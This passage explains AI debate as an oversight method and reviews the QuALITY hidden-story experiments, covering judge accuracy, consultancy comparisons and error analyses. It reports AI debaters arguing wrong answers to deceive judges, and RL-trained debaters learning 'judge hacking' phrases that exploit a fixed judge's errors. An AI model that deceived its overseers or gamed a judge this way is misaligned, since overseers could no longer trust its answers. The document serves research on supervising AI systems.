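2. Alice gives a total for each half of the ledger: 34,000 for entries 1 to 512 and 36,100 for the rest. The judge checks that the two figures add up to 70,100.
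3. Bob says which half is wrong. At least one of them must be, since together they make a wrong total. He chooses entries 513 to 1,024.
4. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob chooses again, and they continue. The disputed part shrinks to 512 entries, then 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes ten halvings.
5. Alice has now committed herself to a figure for one entry. She says that entry 700 is 190. The judge looks at entry 700, which is 90, and Bob wins.

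If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could only have disputed correct figures, and the last entry would have matched hers.

The judge could be Carol or Dan. Carol isn't allowed to see the ledger, but when the debate ends, software shows her entry 700 and guarantees that it is genuine. Dan has the ledger but only ten minutes, which isn't enough for 1,023 additions, so at the end he reads entry 700. Carol and Dan check the same ten small sums, read the same entry and reach the same verdict, so Alice and Bob could hold the debate without knowing which judge they had.

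This is because the definition used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues counts the bits that a judge inspects, whether the other bits are hidden or visible. Their cross-examination would shorten the debate further. Alice would write out all 1,023 sums at once, Bob would point to a wrong one, and the judge would check only that sum.

Hiding the ledger from Carol is a slightly harsher restriction than giving Dan too little time to read it. Carol needs the software's guarantee, because without it Alice could insist that the entry was 190. Dan might glance down the page and notice that no entry is above 100. Both judges also rely on Bob to find the wrong half, which he can't always do when the flaw in an argument is well hidden. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which a later method called prover-estimator debate tries to solve.

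Suppose instead that entry 700 records a payment of 190 that the firm will owe only if a business it bought meets a sales target. Alice says the ledger should count it as 190, and Bob says 90. They agree on what the entry says but disagree about how to value a payment the firm may never owe.

A third judge, Erin, has the ledger and a week to study it, but knows no accounting. The ten halvings bring her to entry 700 as quickly as they brought Carol and Dan, but she can only guess whether it is right, and reading the other 1,023 entries would not help. Carol, if she is an accountant, can still decide the dispute as soon as the software shows her the entry. Both judges would have guessed at the total without the debate, but only Erin is still guessing after it. An experimenter who had tested only judges like Carol would conclude that debate solves the problem.

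Sometimes the debaters can explain further. If a written accounting standard covers such payments, they can take Erin through it clause by clause. Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the judge has never heard of a functor. The judge can still see, just from the form of the argument, that if a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then that functor is unique too.

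This works when someone can apply the unfamiliar concepts mechanically. Irving and colleagues point out that people constantly reason with complex concepts in ways nobody knows how to formalise. They add that a sophisticated argument may persuade the judge only if she first accepts that its method is sound. For example, if valuing the payment means multiplying its size by the probability that the firm will owe it, someone who had never met probability would first need convincing that this calculation was sensible.

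### Access and understanding

A judge has a limit on *access* if showing her the right small piece of material would lead her to the right verdict. Carol's inability to see the ledger, Dan's lack of time, and a judge's slowness at large amounts of simple arithmetic are all limits of this kind. Poor memory may be one too. According to Irving and colleagues, the PSPACE result still holds for a judge who can take in only a few statements at a time, although they suspect that people would find judging this way unnatural and make more mistakes.

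A judge has a limit on *understanding* if she could see the decisive piece and still not know what follows from it. Erin, for example, does not know what entry 700 means for the total. Other judges may be unable to tell whether a step in an argument is valid, or may have misunderstood the question, as the layperson did in the OpenAI debate about P and BPP.

A judge may also not understand how the parts of an answer combine. This is easy to overlook in the ledger example, because everyone knows that two halves add up to a whole. Irving and colleagues say that debate handles many pieces of evidence perfectly when they combine through a simple operation such as addition, but may not do so in general. For example, there is no agreed way to combine verdicts on how well each half of the firm is run into a verdict on the whole firm.

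The models in both traditions mostly assume that the judge has no limits on understanding. Irving and colleagues' program H always judges the final statement correctly. Kovařík and Carey assume a judge who knows exactly how the features determine the answer and updates her beliefs without error, and they leave biased judges to future work. Glazer and Rubinstein assume a listener who knows which side each report supports, but they also consider debate rules that must be easy to put into words. With five capital cities in place of the five reports, the best rule for replies that refers only to whether a city is in the Far East makes seven mistakes instead of three.

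The distinction between access and understanding differs from the distinction between a knowledge gap and a capability gap. Dan faces a capability gap, since nothing is hidden from him, but the theory treats him almost exactly like Carol. Hiding a text from the judge is therefore a reasonable way to model one part of a capability gap, the debaters' ability to read, search and calculate more than the judge can, but a poor way to model Erin's situation.

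A judge's accuracy without help cannot show whether her access or her understanding is limited. Jiang and colleagues have doubts about knowledge gaps, but their definition of capability does not separate the two limits either. In their formal model, each participant has a capability κ, and unaided accuracy depends only on κ and increases with it. Carol, Dan and Erin can only guess at the total, so all three have the same κ.

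Jiang and colleagues also assume that as a judge's capability falls to zero, her chance of choosing correctly between two disputed answers falls to one half, whatever the debaters say. This assumption fits Erin but not Dan. Dan sees the whole question, as their model requires, and without help he could only guess, yet the ten halvings always lead him to the right answer. Answering difficult exam questions alone, the judges in their experiments scored between 11% and 26%. Such scores could reflect missing facts, too little computation or a failure to follow the subject.

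The full-access baseline would help tell these cases apart, as long as the judge also had plenty of time. Carol would improve once she had the ledger and Dan once he had a free afternoon, but Erin already has both and is still guessing.

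## Human debaters and a judge who has not read the story

An experimenter can put anyone in Carol's position by hiding a document from them. The document must take a while to read, and the questions about it must already have settled answers. Researchers at New York University (NYU) had suitable material because they had just built a large reading test.

### Questions about long stories

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a test of how well language models understand long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts. Most are science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Hired writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers.

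Two groups of checkers then tried the questions. One group read the whole text with no time limit, answered, and said which wrong answer was the most tempting. The other group had 45 seconds per question to skim the text or search it for keywords. Pang and colleagues dropped any question that most of the careful readers found ambiguous. They labelled a question hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, which was true of half the set. Three new readers then answered each question, and their majority answer was right for 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

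This setup has most of what Irving and Askell had asked for in a test task. Each question has a known answer and a wrong answer that careful readers found tempting. There are thousands of questions, and the stories are far too long to fit into a debate. The debaters type their arguments, so their tone of voice cannot give them away. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help to the judge in answering a question such as why a spy sold guns.

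A judge who has not read the story can still sometimes guess the right answer. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested with only the question and the four answers got 43.3% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Debate experiments keep only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, which probably removes many of the clues. Bowman points out that the stories are also on the web, so experimenters have to keep judges off the internet.

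### Arguments alongside a quick look at the story

The first debate experiments on QuALITY, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges the whole story but only 90 seconds to use it. The judges were limited by time rather than by access to the text.

Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers to each question. They had up to 500 characters for the argument and could attach one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Writers on opposite sides worked independently, so they could not reply to each other. They earned a bonus of 10 cents when they argued for the right answer and a judge chose it, and 50 cents when they argued for a wrong answer and a judge chose it, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

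The judges were 194 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They worked with only the story, with the story and the quotations, or with the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not.

One possible reason was that nobody had rebutted the arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. These judges had up to five minutes for each of two judgments, one after the opening arguments and one after the rebuttals. They abstained about 7% of the time.

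| Judges who were right | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn study | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Two-turn study, after opening arguments | | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Two-turn study, after rebuttals | | 74.8% | 72.2% |

The one-turn figures cover about half of that study's questions, where the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and seemed the most tempting to careful ones. Results on the other questions fall in the same order. In the two-turn study, the small drop when judges saw arguments was not statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues also tried paying judges more to abstain when unsure. Judges then gave between 4.5 and 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments.

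Poor writing does not seem to be the cause. The researchers graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and every average was above 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they opposed. But judges in the one-turn study may hardly have read the arguments. Half of them finished within 54 seconds when they had the story and quotations, and within 57 seconds when they also had two arguments of up to 500 characters each. They must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. A quarter of the judges who answered a survey mistrusted the arguments altogether.

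The result looks a little better for debate if the quotations count as part of the debate, as they do in most later experiments. Together, the quotations and arguments raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.7%, but the arguments that the writers added to their quotations did not help.

### A judge who sees only quotations

Michael and colleagues, also at NYU, then hid the story from the judge altogether. They recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's competitive debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The undergraduates came in for several hours a week over several months, according to Bowman.

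The questions were all hard questions about science fiction stories. Michael and colleagues also left out any question that careful readers thought a sentence or two of the story could answer, since a debater might settle it with a single quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, or about 6,300 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks).

A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states how probable each one is.
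2. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either stops or asks for another round. The judge can also put questions to the debaters.
4. In later rounds, one debater writes first and the other replies. The judge sees neither statement until both are ready, because the dishonest debater often takes longer.

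Each statement could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, which the software highlighted in yellow. Together, the two debaters could reveal up to 500 characters of the story per round, about 1.8% of an average story. The total was the same in consultancy.

The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right straight away scores 0. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1, and giving the right answer only a 1% chance scores −6.6. Judges who want a good average therefore do best to report what they really believe.

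The second term discourages judges from prolonging the debate for little benefit. Michael and colleagues calculate that a judge who is 90% sure should continue for another round if it will raise that confidence by as little as two percentage points. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length, so a debater who expected to lose had no reason to end the debate early. The scores determined places on a leaderboard, while pay was hourly.

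One debate was about *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to Cubans. The honest debater had to argue that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, while the dishonest debater had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured any disturbance near the United States. The honest debater quoted a report that two arrested Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. After this round, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 30%.

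The honest debater then quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and the judge moved to 60%. In the last round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and the judge moved to 99%. Michael and colleagues picked this example because a consultancy on the same question ended with the wrong answer. The judge in the consultancy heard only from someone arguing that Pashkov wanted to cause trouble for the Americans.

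### Debate against consultancy

Michael and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with human judges. The debaters and consultants were either humans or GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
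| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies and revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support nearly every claim with a quotation.

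A judge who had read the whole story would not score 100%, because some of the official answers are doubtful. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the answers. They did not measure how often judges would have been right with no help, but in 91% of the debates the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%. If the judge-alone baseline is taken as 50%, debate closed about 80% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, and consultancy closed about 56%.

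The experiment was not tightly controlled. Data collection began in February 2023, but Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. By then the judges had had much more practice with debates than with consultancies, which may account for some of the ten-point difference. The difference remained statistically significant, though barely, after the researchers allowed for differences in skill between judges.

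Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. This partly explains the poor average scores. In every condition except human debate, judges would have scored better by giving a probability of 50% at the start and stopping immediately.

Michael and colleagues went through the wrong verdicts from the human sessions and labelled what had gone wrong, often with more than one label per session. These were the most common problems:

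| Problem | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | |
| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other side | 0% | 21% |
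| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |

Michael and colleagues find the pattern encouraging because better debaters should overlook less evidence and more patient judges should be less likely to stop too early, whereas better consultants would hide evidence more effectively. The two most accurate judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged. However, the researchers acknowledge that practice would also improve dishonest debaters, and that the dishonest debaters in their experiment may have missed strategies that would have worked. The percentages are also based on only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind, so the 46% is about 11 debates.

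Several of these problems have little to do with the story being hidden from the judge. A judge who misreads the question or misses a clear argument has misunderstood or not paid attention, and more quotations would not necessarily fix that.

With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). They found they could often expose it by asking it to summarize the whole story or give its views on the other answer. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. An opponent adds little when the judge can already see through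 the liar, so this result is stronger evidence about GPT-4 in 2023 than about debate. Khan and colleagues soon returned to the same questions with language models that argued much better.

### Why the debaters cannot quote freely

As with the hidden images, the experiment depends on limiting what the debaters can reveal. If they could quote without limit, the judge could read the whole story in about half an hour, and the experiment would measure only the full-access baseline.

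At 500 characters per round, the debaters could quote an average story in full in 56 rounds, but the penalty in the judge's score keeps the debate from running that long. A judge who continues 20 times loses a whole point, and so can do no better than one who said 50% and stopped immediately. By that point the debaters could have quoted only a little over a third of the story.

In practice, the human debates ended long before that, and the debaters used about 360 of their 500 characters per round. But the limit still affected what judges could see. In the Pashkov debate, the judge twice asked the dishonest debater for the full passage about the arms sale. The debater replied that it was longer than the limit allowed and supplied part of it.

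Michael and colleagues chose the 250-character limit by trial and error. In pilot debates, they found that debaters did not always use the extra space longer limits gave them, and that shorter limits made it hard to argue coherently. The limit is a practical compromise, not an estimate of how much of an advanced system's knowledge a person could take in.

The choice matters because judges rely heavily on quotations. In the one-turn study, quotations were the part of the package that helped, and 81% of the human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotes. A more generous limit could therefore raise accuracy even if the arguments did not improve.

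Each extra round of a QuALITY debate gives the judge more of the story, so a very long debate would remove the knowledge gap it was meant to test. This limits what researchers can learn from QuALITY, and Bowman gives it as a reason for building GPQA, a harder test made up of science questions that skilled people from other fields usually get wrong even with plenty of time and the internet.

### Why the studies disagree

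The studies by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from arguments, while the study by Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit from debate. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues gave all judges the quotations and compared those who also saw arguments with those who did not. Michael and colleagues compared two opposed speakers with one. Arguments may not help a judge who can look at the story, while an opponent protects a judge who has to rely on what someone says about it.

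The rest of the disagreement seems most likely to come from how much the judge could read. With the story and quotations, judges in the two-turn study were already right about 75% of the time, so the arguments could add at most 20 points or so. Judges who saw none of the story started near 50%. In both earlier studies, judges could also click on a quotation to see it in context, so they could catch a misleading one themselves. In a hidden-text debate, they depend on the opponent to catch it. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about skimming but mention only the 90-second limit. Judges in the two-turn study had up to five minutes, which makes the point stronger.

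Length is a weaker explanation. The debates run by Michael and colleagues averaged 2.7 rounds, only slightly more than two, and a second turn did not help the judges in the earlier study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found judges equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. But the possibility of another round may matter even if nobody uses it, because a debater who knows that the judge can always continue has more reason to avoid claims the opponent could expose than a writer who knows that nobody will reply.

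Judges could also ask questions in the later experiment. Michael and colleagues found that when judges could not ask questions in pilot debates, they sometimes stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. Even without asking questions, though, people became more accurate when Carro and colleagues gave them finished transcripts of debates about science and technology.

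Finally, the participants were very different. Judges in the one-turn study earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right, and usually spent about a minute on each. Judges in the later experiment earned an hourly wage, practised for months and discussed their mistakes in regular feedback sessions. The later experiment's debaters were also more experienced. The studies tested length on its own, and in a pilot Parrish and colleagues varied the judges' time with the story from 60 to 120 seconds, which made almost no difference. But the judges' access to the story, their questions and the participants' skill all changed at once between the earlier studies and the later one, so it is impossible to tell from comparing the results how much each contributed.

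### The kind of gap they tested

Michael and colleagues write that they address only "a limited notion of expertise gap", in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. They say it is unclear whether their result would hold for larger gaps in knowledge, or for differences in skill at reasoning and persuasion. Their experiment had almost no difference in skill between debaters and judges, because the same 19 people did both.

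The judges also had no reason to care which answer was right. Michael and colleagues did not test people who already hold strong views, as many would on a political or ethical question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested such people on claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a consultancy. Among judges with sceptical views, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant.

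A further limit is that the debaters' knowledge was written down in front of them, so they could usually settle a question by quoting a few lines. Michael and colleagues point out that experts also have knowledge built up from many examples, such as a trained intuition or a feel for a language, which they may be unable to justify briefly. A native speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to quote a rule against it.

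## Language models debating a text the judge cannot see

By 2023, language models could write a coherent case for an answer, but it was less clear that they could do so for both sides. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 had argued so poorly for wrong answers that adding an opponent did not help the judge. Researchers on two projects tried to do better with the same hidden stories. Success would let researchers run far more debates than people have time for and train the debaters, as the 2018 proposal intends.

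### Anthropic's hidden-passage experiment

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether models at the level of Claude 2, which Anthropic had released that year, were good enough for research on debate. The judge saw a QuALITY question, two possible answers and an argument for each, but not the passage the question was about. The judge and debaters all began as versions of Claude 2, so access to the passage was the main difference between them.

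Radhakrishnan thought a test with a less capable judge would be closer to the situation people will eventually face. But hiding information from the judge was more likely to work with the models available then, and the resulting debates might behave like those with a less capable judge.

In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had become incoherent over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's and answered the objections it could foresee. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

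One of the published transcripts shows two limits of checking quotations automatically. The question is where Dan takes Blote, who wants a time machine. The debater defending the wrong answer, a time machine factory, quotes a real passage in which Dan finds "Time, Incorporated" in a directory. The debater defending the right answer, a prison, explains that Dan was only pretending there was a factory, and quotes him saying "This is where they do time" just before they pass through a barred door. The software marked that second quotation as unverified. The check was so strict that a quotation could fail because of a harmless copying error, so it could discredit good evidence. It also could not reveal that Dan was lying in the genuine passage about the factory.

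Prompting alone produced reasonable arguments for both answers. Radhakrishnan then used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N arguments and the experimenter keeps the one that makes a judge model most confident in the assigned answer. Debaters with a larger N won more often.

Reinforcement learning made the debaters even more persuasive. The reward for an argument was the judge's score for the answer it defended minus the judge's score for the other answer. Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates blind and judged that the debaters were also learning to find better evidence. However, stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

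Training the judge made a difference. The judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions while the debater trained alongside it, and Radhakrishnan tested the judge on 500 other questions.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Judge alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The judge-alone model was trained on the same questions but did not improve on new ones. So the judge had become better at using arguments, not just learned what right answers tend to look like.

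Training the judge also stopped the debater from exploiting certain phrases that had swayed the fixed judge in initial experiments. When defending a wrong answer, the debater would open by saying that the other answer might seem correct at first glance but that a closer look favoured its own. This was an early case of *judge hacking*, in which a trained model wins approval through the judge's errors. Radhakrishnan expected that researchers would have to keep watching for it.

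### Three rounds, five models and 21 people

Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment without training the debaters. They used five models as debaters and consultants: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the open model Mixtral 8x7B. All except Claude 1.3 also served as judges. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played every role, so the debaters' only advantage over the model judge was access to the story.

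The experiment used only questions about science fiction stories that every careful reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had got wrong. Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote at the same time. Debaters got up to 150 words per argument, and consultants again got twice as many. Both used best-of-16 sampling, in which GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments without seeing the story.

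The quotation checker looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. This check only helps if the judge uses the result. With the first set of instructions, the model judge gave invented quotations as much weight as real ones. Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions, then tested them by relabelling one side's real quotations as unverified. With the new instructions, the judge became less likely to side with the debater whose quotations had been relabelled.

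For the human trial, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Accuracy was not a criterion, since real supervisors would have no answer key. These 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, without being told how they were doing.

| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
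| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 75.6% | 88% |
| Full access | 92.5% | 89% (borrowed figure) |
| Share of the gap closed by consultancy | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Share of the gap closed by debate | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The model judge's accuracies come from the same 47 questions, a small sample, but Khan and colleagues also found that debate closed about 60% of the gap on a larger set of 400 questions.

The 0.97 for human judges is much less reliable. Khan and colleagues never gave their judges the stories to read, and took the 89% from the QuALITY paper. They regard it as a lower bound because QuALITY's readers chose between four answers and faced some questions that Khan and colleagues excluded as ambiguous. If people with the story could get every question right, debate would have closed 0.70 of the gap and consultancy 0.45. The 60% baseline is also a problem because it comes from a separate test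 with 24 different questions, but neither figure affects debate's ten-point lead over consultancy.

The human judges were slightly underconfident after debates, unlike the overconfident judges in the earlier NYU experiment. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

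The benefit of debate depended heavily on the judge's ability, even though the experiment was about hidden information. GPT-4-Turbo gained a lot from debates, Claude 2.1 gained a little, and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no clear benefit, according to Dan Valentine, one of the researchers. All three judges read the same arguments, and none could see the story. A weaker judge adds a capability gap to the knowledge gap, and most of the benefit then seems to disappear.

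### More persuasive debaters

The finding in the paper's title concerns what happens as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues wanted to measure skill without an answer key, so they counted wins. They entered 20 debaters in a tournament, made by combining four models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling and revision. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers, so that nobody gained from being given the easier side. The win rates gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, where the predicted chance of beating an opponent is

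1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a new set of questions. The judge picked the right answer more often when the debaters had a higher rating, with all three models that Khan and colleagues tried as judges. Higher-rated debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but the gain was larger when they defended the right answer. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants gained most when they argued for the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell.

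Training a debater to win rewards persuasion, so if persuasion makes debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate, developers have a reason to train with debate. But a high rating may partly reflect skill at finding evidence. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and the stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. A model that understands the story better will win more often and give the judge better material.

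The relationship was also weaker when a model other than the judge selected the arguments. As expected, human judges did worse with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, but they did about equally well with those two, whose ratings were 139 points apart. Outside this experiment, the evidence is weaker. Radhakrishnan saw no strong effect, and Kenton and colleagues found only a small one across nine tasks. They also found that choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Debate seems useful even without such optimisation, since Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the original experiment without it on a small budget and still found a benefit.

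Another reason for doubt is that developers had trained all these models to be honest, and a model defending a wrong answer would sometimes concede. A concession makes the judge look accurate but doesn't show whether debate can expose a determined liar. Khan and colleagues worked hard to prevent concessions, and partly for this reason they tuned their instructions to raise win rates, ignoring accuracy. They still say it is unclear whether their results would hold for deceptive models.

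### Evidence or argument

Debate gives the judge quotations from the story and arguments about what they mean, both of which a judge working alone lacks. To separate their effects, Khan and colleagues ran debates with only quotations, with only arguments and with both, using GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and the same was true in consultancy.

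Their explanation is that free prose helps the debater who is wrong. The story usually contains better evidence for the right answer, and a debater who can only quote is limited to what the story contains, while one who can also write arguments can explain that evidence away. They kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find such transcripts more natural to read. They didn't test human judges with quotations alone, but the result fits the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that quotations helped people and added arguments did not.

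Giving debaters more rounds to reply to each other did not help either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. The debaters write simultaneously, so neither has seen the other's case in the first round, and a judge who stops there has read only rebuttals to objections that a debater anticipated. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

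The mistakes support the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer and labelled each with one or more causes.

| Problem | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest side did not respond adequately to the other | | 26% |
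| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Right answer required large inferences from the text | 4% | 14% |
| Judge drew an invalid conclusion | 4% | 2% |

Most of these problems concern whether the judge saw the decisive line. Bad logic contributed to only 2% of the wrong verdicts after debates. In the terms used earlier for Carol and Erin, these judges mostly lacked access rather than understanding, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether debate can help someone who has the evidence but cannot follow it.

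The opponent still had a purpose because, as in economists' models of disclosure, it gains by showing the judge the line that a dishonest consultant would leave out. This can work even if nobody writes a good rebuttal. It would be useful to compare the debaters' quotations with ones picked by a neutral search program. If judges did as well with those, the contest between debaters would be contributing little.

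Rebuttal may also have failed because the debaters were bad at it. They often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of producing new ones, and Khan and colleagues suspect that later rounds would be more useful if honest debaters chose better evidence. Debaters failed to respond in 26% of the debates that the judge got wrong, so a good reply might have changed some of those verdicts. The null result on rounds therefore applies to the models of early 2024, and is weaker evidence about debate between systems that argue well.

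### Whether the judge already knew the stories

If a model judge was trained on a story, the knowledge gap between the judge and the debaters may not exist as intended. The science fiction stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) notes that leading models may have been trained on Gutenberg texts.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) measured how much models knew about the QuALITY texts by asking the original four-choice questions with the title and author but not the text. GPT-4 got 51.3% right and GPT-3.5 got 44.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With the text, they got 86.1% and 72.6%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the collection was "sufficiently niche" for their purpose of teaching models unfamiliar material.

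Much of the excess over 25% probably comes from clues in the wording, which an earlier model had used to score 43.3%. Such clues would account for almost all of GPT-3.5's score and all but about eight points of GPT-4's. The remaining points could come from memory or better guessing.

A model may also have seen a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, directly on the QuALITY texts, and its score on the questions fell below its original 39.5%. The score rose to 56.2% when they instead trained it on 455 million tokens that GPT-4-Turbo had written about the people, places and ideas in those texts. Famous books are therefore a greater risk than obscure magazine stories, because many people have discussed them online.

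Khan and colleagues used the judge-alone baseline to check for contamination. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, no better than chance, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The judge-alone prompt omits even the story's title, whereas a debate adds characters' names and exact sentences, which might be enough for a model to recognise the story and recall its ending. A stricter baseline would give the judge the title and a few quotations irrelevant to the question.

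Two other results make it unlikely that memory explains the gain. The model judge did worse when debaters could not use verified quotations, and losing them should have mattered less to a judge who remembered the plot. Human judges, who had probably never read these stories, scored 28 points higher with debate than in the separate judge-alone test. Radhakrishnan's judge did score 67% alone, but that test included magazine articles as well as fiction. One question was about how a president could conceal an affair, and a model could guess the answer sensibly from general knowledge. Anyone who repeats these experiments with a newer judge will need to measure the baseline again, because QuALITY's questions and answers have been public since 2021.

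### The criticism after publication

When the paper by Khan and colleagues appeared in February 2024, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, objected that its abstract overstated the result. The commenter called hidden-passage debate on QuALITY "actually pretty narrow as far as domains go" and said that, as they understood it, debate had failed in several other domains. They also noted that the debaters were better informed than the judge but no cleverer.

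Valentine agreed that the domain was narrow and that debate needed testing elsewhere, and promised to revise the abstract. The February abstract said that debate "consistently helps" judges answer questions, without naming a task. The final version names QuALITY and adds that the judges are "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, which makes clear that the experiment tested a knowledge gap.

Valentine also confirmed that the group had first tried, unsuccessfully, debates with nothing hidden from the judge. They had spent only a few weeks on those tests and had trained no models, so Valentine did not consider the failures strong evidence against debate. Valentine acknowledged that the link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy had been tested only on QuALITY.

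Both sides of the exchange wanted to see a capability gap tested. Khan and colleagues recommend in their paper returning to weaker judges and harder subjects once better models exist. Valentine described a test for GPT-5, which did not yet exist. It would debate before GPT-4, with no hidden information, on tasks where it was much better than GPT-4 when each worked alone. Valentine would think less of debate if GPT-4 did no better after the debates than on its own.

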